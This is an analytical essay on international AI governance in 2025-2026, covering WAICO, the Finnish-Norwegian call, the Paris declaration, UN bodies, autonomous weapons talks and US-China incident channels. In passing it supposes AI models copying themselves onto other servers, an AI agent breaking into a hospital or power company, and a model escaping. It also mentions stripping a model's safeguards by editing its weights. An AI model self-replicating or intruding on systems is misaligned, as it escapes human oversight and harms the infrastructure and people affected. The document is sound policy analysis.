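China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

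Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026) reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 10 November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes beneficial, safe and equitable AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds that it aims to increase access to AI technologies and services. A government could support all of these aims without changing anything about the models its companies train.

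A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can also admit observers, including states that have not joined. Much will depend on how the Council votes. With one vote per member and a simple majority, any 20 of the 38 members could outvote China. Under consensus, China could block any decision, but so could a small member such as Dominica. China would have great influence either way, because it hosts the headquarters and is by far the strongest AI developer in the group.

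WAICO did not begin operating when its founding agreement was signed, although several news outlets described it as established in July. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes called China the first founding member to approve it and described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news service, reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and that its foreign ministry would notify China. Most of the other founders have yet to approve the agreement domestically.

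The United States did not sign, and the only European countries AsiaOne names are Russia, Belarus and Serbia. The organisation is open to all sovereign states, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. This rule leaves out Taiwan and its chip factories, because China does not recognise the island as a state. WAICO therefore has little influence over the chip supply chain.

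Its clearest benefit so far comes from China alone. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over the next five years. This is more precise than most promises of its kind, but small. If the 37 other founding members shared all the places equally, each would get about 27 a year. Xi made the promise in a speech rather than in the treaty, so a country that received no places could not accuse China of breaking the treaty.

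On non-aggression, WAICO adds only a reference to the UN Charter, which its members had already accepted. A shared reference to the Charter guarantees little. Georgia, for example, signed two weeks after Russia, whose troops have held two Georgian regions since 2008.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Reports of the September call give different numbers of signatories, mostly because they count different things. The President of Finland published it on 21 September with 22 names. These include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the President of the European Commission, so the names represent 20 countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders from more than twenty countries had signed and that France had not. The call remains open for endorsement, so any count is accurate only as of its date.

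The signatories are more varied than those of a typical Western declaration and include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Two months earlier, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO, so at least one government saw no conflict between supporting WAICO and signing the declaration. Neither the United States nor China had signed.

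The call contains requests for three groups. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution for standards, verification, and meetings when AI systems reach capability thresholds.

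The first request has a gap because only governments can make tests mandatory, and most frontier developers fall under the jurisdiction of the two governments that did not take part. The request for common standards is easier to meet. It is also partly a public-interest commitment, since it would help countries without their own testing institutes judge the models they import.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious idea in any of these texts, but the leaders asked states only to "explore" it. They did not say who would measure the thresholds or what would happen at the meeting. Suppose states had to convene once a model could complete a month-long software project on its own. A company might start using such a model in March, only internally, then finish testing it in April and report it in May. Governments would then meet in June to discuss a system that had been running for three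 months.

To be useful, the threshold would have to be well below the level that governments fear, and companies would have to report internal models within days. States would also need to agree on a response beforehand, as in Wagman's proposal for a pact between the United States and China. Otherwise they would start negotiating when the country with the new model had the least reason to compromise.

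### The Paris declaration

France hosted its own meeting seven weeks later. About 50 people took part, many by video. The declaration they produced on 9 November is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments.

The list changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The version on Government.nl the next morning adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, and drops the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds the word "verification" to that list, but this does not commit anyone to inspections.

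Five of the nine states had also signed the September call. The other fifteen signatories, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, were not on the Paris list on 10 November.

The signatories made three groups of commitments. They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish their test results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. They will also set up a public repository, which could hold testing methods, risk assessments and stress-test results. Sharing this work would help countries that cannot afford to do it themselves.

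The second group concerns responsibility. Signatories promise credible independent testing and strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Governments accept that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use, and work on internal governance with clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

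The signatories commit to sharing information and giving early warning of serious incidents. They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without losing their jobs or facing prosecution.

The wording varies a good deal in strength. Developers "commit" to shutdown mechanisms but only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, for instance by editing its weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests (abliteration). They support outside testing "where appropriate" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that already allowed some outside testing could sign without changing much.

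The promise about shutdowns has a similar weakness. Each company will have a switch, but the declaration has no rule for when the company must use it. If a model began copying itself to other computers, the company would decide how serious that was, and it might be reluctant to turn off a product that earned millions of dollars a day. Under the shutdown clause proposed earlier, an independent panel would make that decision.

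*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

The criticism is fair, but the declaration covers some of the most advanced models in the world because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, even though the US government did not. An agreement among the nine governments alone could not have done this. However, the companies promise to follow safety standards set by national authorities, and the US administration prefers to work with companies rather than regulate them. The governments that signed could make the promise more demanding by adopting strict standards for any model sold in their markets.

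According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the chair. That would put the standards before both the United States and China, though the United States has recently won support there for avoiding new AI regulators.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the Security Council

General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year, without telling governments what to do. Governments and others meet yearly at the Dialogue to discuss AI governance. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI, so neither can address non-aggression.

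The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, over strong American objections (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no.

The panel finished its first report in time for the Dialogue's first session in Geneva that summer. The UN convened all 193 member states there, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel and the Dialogue are the only new AI bodies in which every country has a place. They have kept to their timetable, but they are also the weakest of the new bodies. The panel can warn governments of a danger, but it has no right to enter laboratories, so it knows only what companies and governments choose to reveal about unreleased models.

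Unlike these bodies, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. It met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, and Bengio asked for proof of safety before training as well as before release. No other proposal before governments that autumn went as far. The Paris signatories listed the meeting among the efforts they were building on, but they did not require developers to prove anything to outsiders before a training run.

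The Council is unlikely to adopt such a rule, since the United States and China can each veto it. A meeting there can still put evidence in front of the governments that would have to act, and make it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed working towards a non-binding agreement over five years, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

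Both countries belong to the weapons convention under which the talks take place, and so does China. Their participation is the great strength of the process, but it is also the main weakness, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision. The talks went on for thirteen years before members agreed to start drafting, which is discouraging.

Even a strong text would cover only part of a non-aggression commitment, because it would restrict which weapons a state may use but not whom it may attack. The rules would be most useful against accidents, such as two automated systems escalating a border clash before either government understood what had happened.

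### Steps between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on a dialogue. Announcements around the Shenzhen summit in November added "minimum guardrails" and a human role in military decisions.

The incident channel is probably the most practical of these steps. An AI agent that broke into a foreign hospital or power company could easily look like a government attack, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. In a similar 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That promise was fairly easy to apply because both sides knew what a nuclear accident was.

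For AI, governments would have to define an incident. If an American company's agent copied itself onto a server in Shanghai, someone would need to decide whether that counted, who should make the call, and how much the company had to reveal about the fault that caused it. A more useful report would also reveal more to a rival about weaknesses in American models.

A channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to speak. Governments tend to suspend contact to show anger, which is when they need it most. The two countries could reduce this risk by having technical officials run the AI channel and test it every week, so that using it would not look like a political concession.

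The statement on military decisions also has a precedent. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Control is a stronger requirement than a role, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of fifty targets plays a role in the decision but hardly controls it. A better commitment would require that a named commander have enough time and information to refuse.

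The term "minimum guardrails" is vague until both countries can tell when one has been broken. If it came to mean that neither would release a model that could help make a pathogen, they could at least compare tests. The announcement is mildly surprising because Brookings and other observers had expected less from the autumn talks, but it is far from the agreement on limits that some former American officials want.

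Restrictions on chips tightened at the same time. PolicyCN describes American controls on advanced chips and model weights as already intensifying in July, and reports that China regards them as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. Such controls need not prevent agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated missile limits while COCOM restricted Soviet access to Western technology. But export controls do make it harder to agree on limits to AI training, because a Chinese government that expects to fall further behind in chips has a reason to train what it can now. It will also want to know whether accepting limits would end the controls.

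### Why Washington and Beijing disagree

The American government objects to international authority over AI, but it is willing to talk. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, objects that international organisations have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have influenced standards for facial recognition and surveillance. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel, American diplomats called it an overreach of the UN's mandate.

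Each complaint has some merit. Several of the texts are vague, and China does try to shape technical standards, as every large country does. The objection to the panel is much weaker, because a committee of 40 scientists who are not allowed to recommend policy is a very modest form of control. The US position is also at least partly self-defeating for anyone who worries about Chinese influence on AI rules, because WAICO now has 38 founding members and the United States is not one of them.

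The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the main criticism when he told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a natural development of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. A Chinese research institute cited by PolicyCN goes further and contrasts an open Chinese approach with an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups. This description is partisan, since China introduced its own export controls in 2025 on rare-earth metals, some of which chipmakers need.

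China says it prefers UN and Shanghai bodies because it supports multilateralism. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, Chinese officials describe WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South, meant to narrow the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Many developing countries evidently find this attractive, and they have a seat in WAICO from the beginning.

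China also has reasons it does not advertise, since it gains if other countries adopt its models and see the American chip restrictions as unfair. SESEC describes WAICO as oriented towards developing countries and as a counterpart to a partnership linked to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, calls WAICO an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system. That is awkward for China, which says such decisions belong at the UN, although Guterres attended the signing and did not seem to object.

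A more serious doubt is that China can easily favour bodies in which every state has a voice while none of them can inspect its data centres. Neither the UN panel nor WAICO has been given inspectors. China could answer this doubt by proposing that WAICO test Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Such a proposal would greatly weaken the American argument that Beijing wants influence without obligations.

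### The agreements measured against the seven choices

The table uses the signatories on record on 10 November for WAICO and the Paris declaration, and on 21 September for the Finnish-Norwegian call.

| Choice | WAICO | September call | Paris declaration | UN panel and Dialogue | Autonomous weapons | US-China steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 38 states, including China | 20 countries and the head of the European Commission | Nine states and nine companies | All UN members | Members of the weapons convention, including both leading states | The two leading states |
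| Benefits | Wider access to AI; China's training places | Expertise and testing for every region | Public test results and tools | Shared scientific evidence | None | None |
| Non-aggression | Existing UN Charter rules | Existing international law | None | Outside its mandate | Possible limits on weapons, not on attacks | A human role in military decisions |
| Limits and checks | None | Thresholds and verification, to be explored | National standards and outside testing | None | Still to be drafted | "Minimum guardrails", not yet precise |
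| Joint development | None | None | Shared tests, no shared model | None | None | None |
| Decisions | A Council | Each government for itself | Each government and company for itself | General Assembly approves the panel | Consensus | Agreement between the two |
| Joining and staying | Training and a seat on the Council | Goodwill | Reputation | Membership is automatic | Pressure from other states | Fear of accidents and war |

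Governments have come closest to agreement on reporting incidents. The September call includes a request that they share reports, the Paris signatories promise to do so, and the United States and China have their own channel. A coalition could quickly build on this by setting a common definition of an incident and a common reporting deadline. Without a common definition, one government might treat a model's escape as an emergency while another treats it as a minor fault.

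No international agreement fully covers non-aggression. Existing texts restate international law or deal with particular weapons, and none forbids a state from using a lead in AI to coerce others. Even the middle powers, which would give up little by promising not to do this, have made no such promise to one another.

No government has accepted a limit on training or agreed to let foreign inspectors look for forbidden training runs. The Finnish-Norwegian call at least lists verification as a task for an institution, so it is the natural starting point for states that want to go further. Its signatories could begin by inspecting one another's largest data centres, without waiting for the United States or China, to find out which of the methods described earlier work in practice.

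Joint development has moved ahead mainly outside these agreements, through the European laboratory EFAI. Macron's larger plan for a shared frontier model is still a proposal. Governments have at best partly settled how to make joint decisions. WAICO has a Council to run its own affairs, but no international body has the power to stop a dangerous project. Voting rules will matter little until an international body has important decisions to make.

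The last unsettled question is how to keep a state in a coalition once it would gain by leaving. Signatories of the Paris declaration or the September call could ignore their promises and lose only some goodwill. WAICO could in principle withhold training from a member that misbehaved, but losing 27 training places a year would not deter a country on the verge of building superintelligence.
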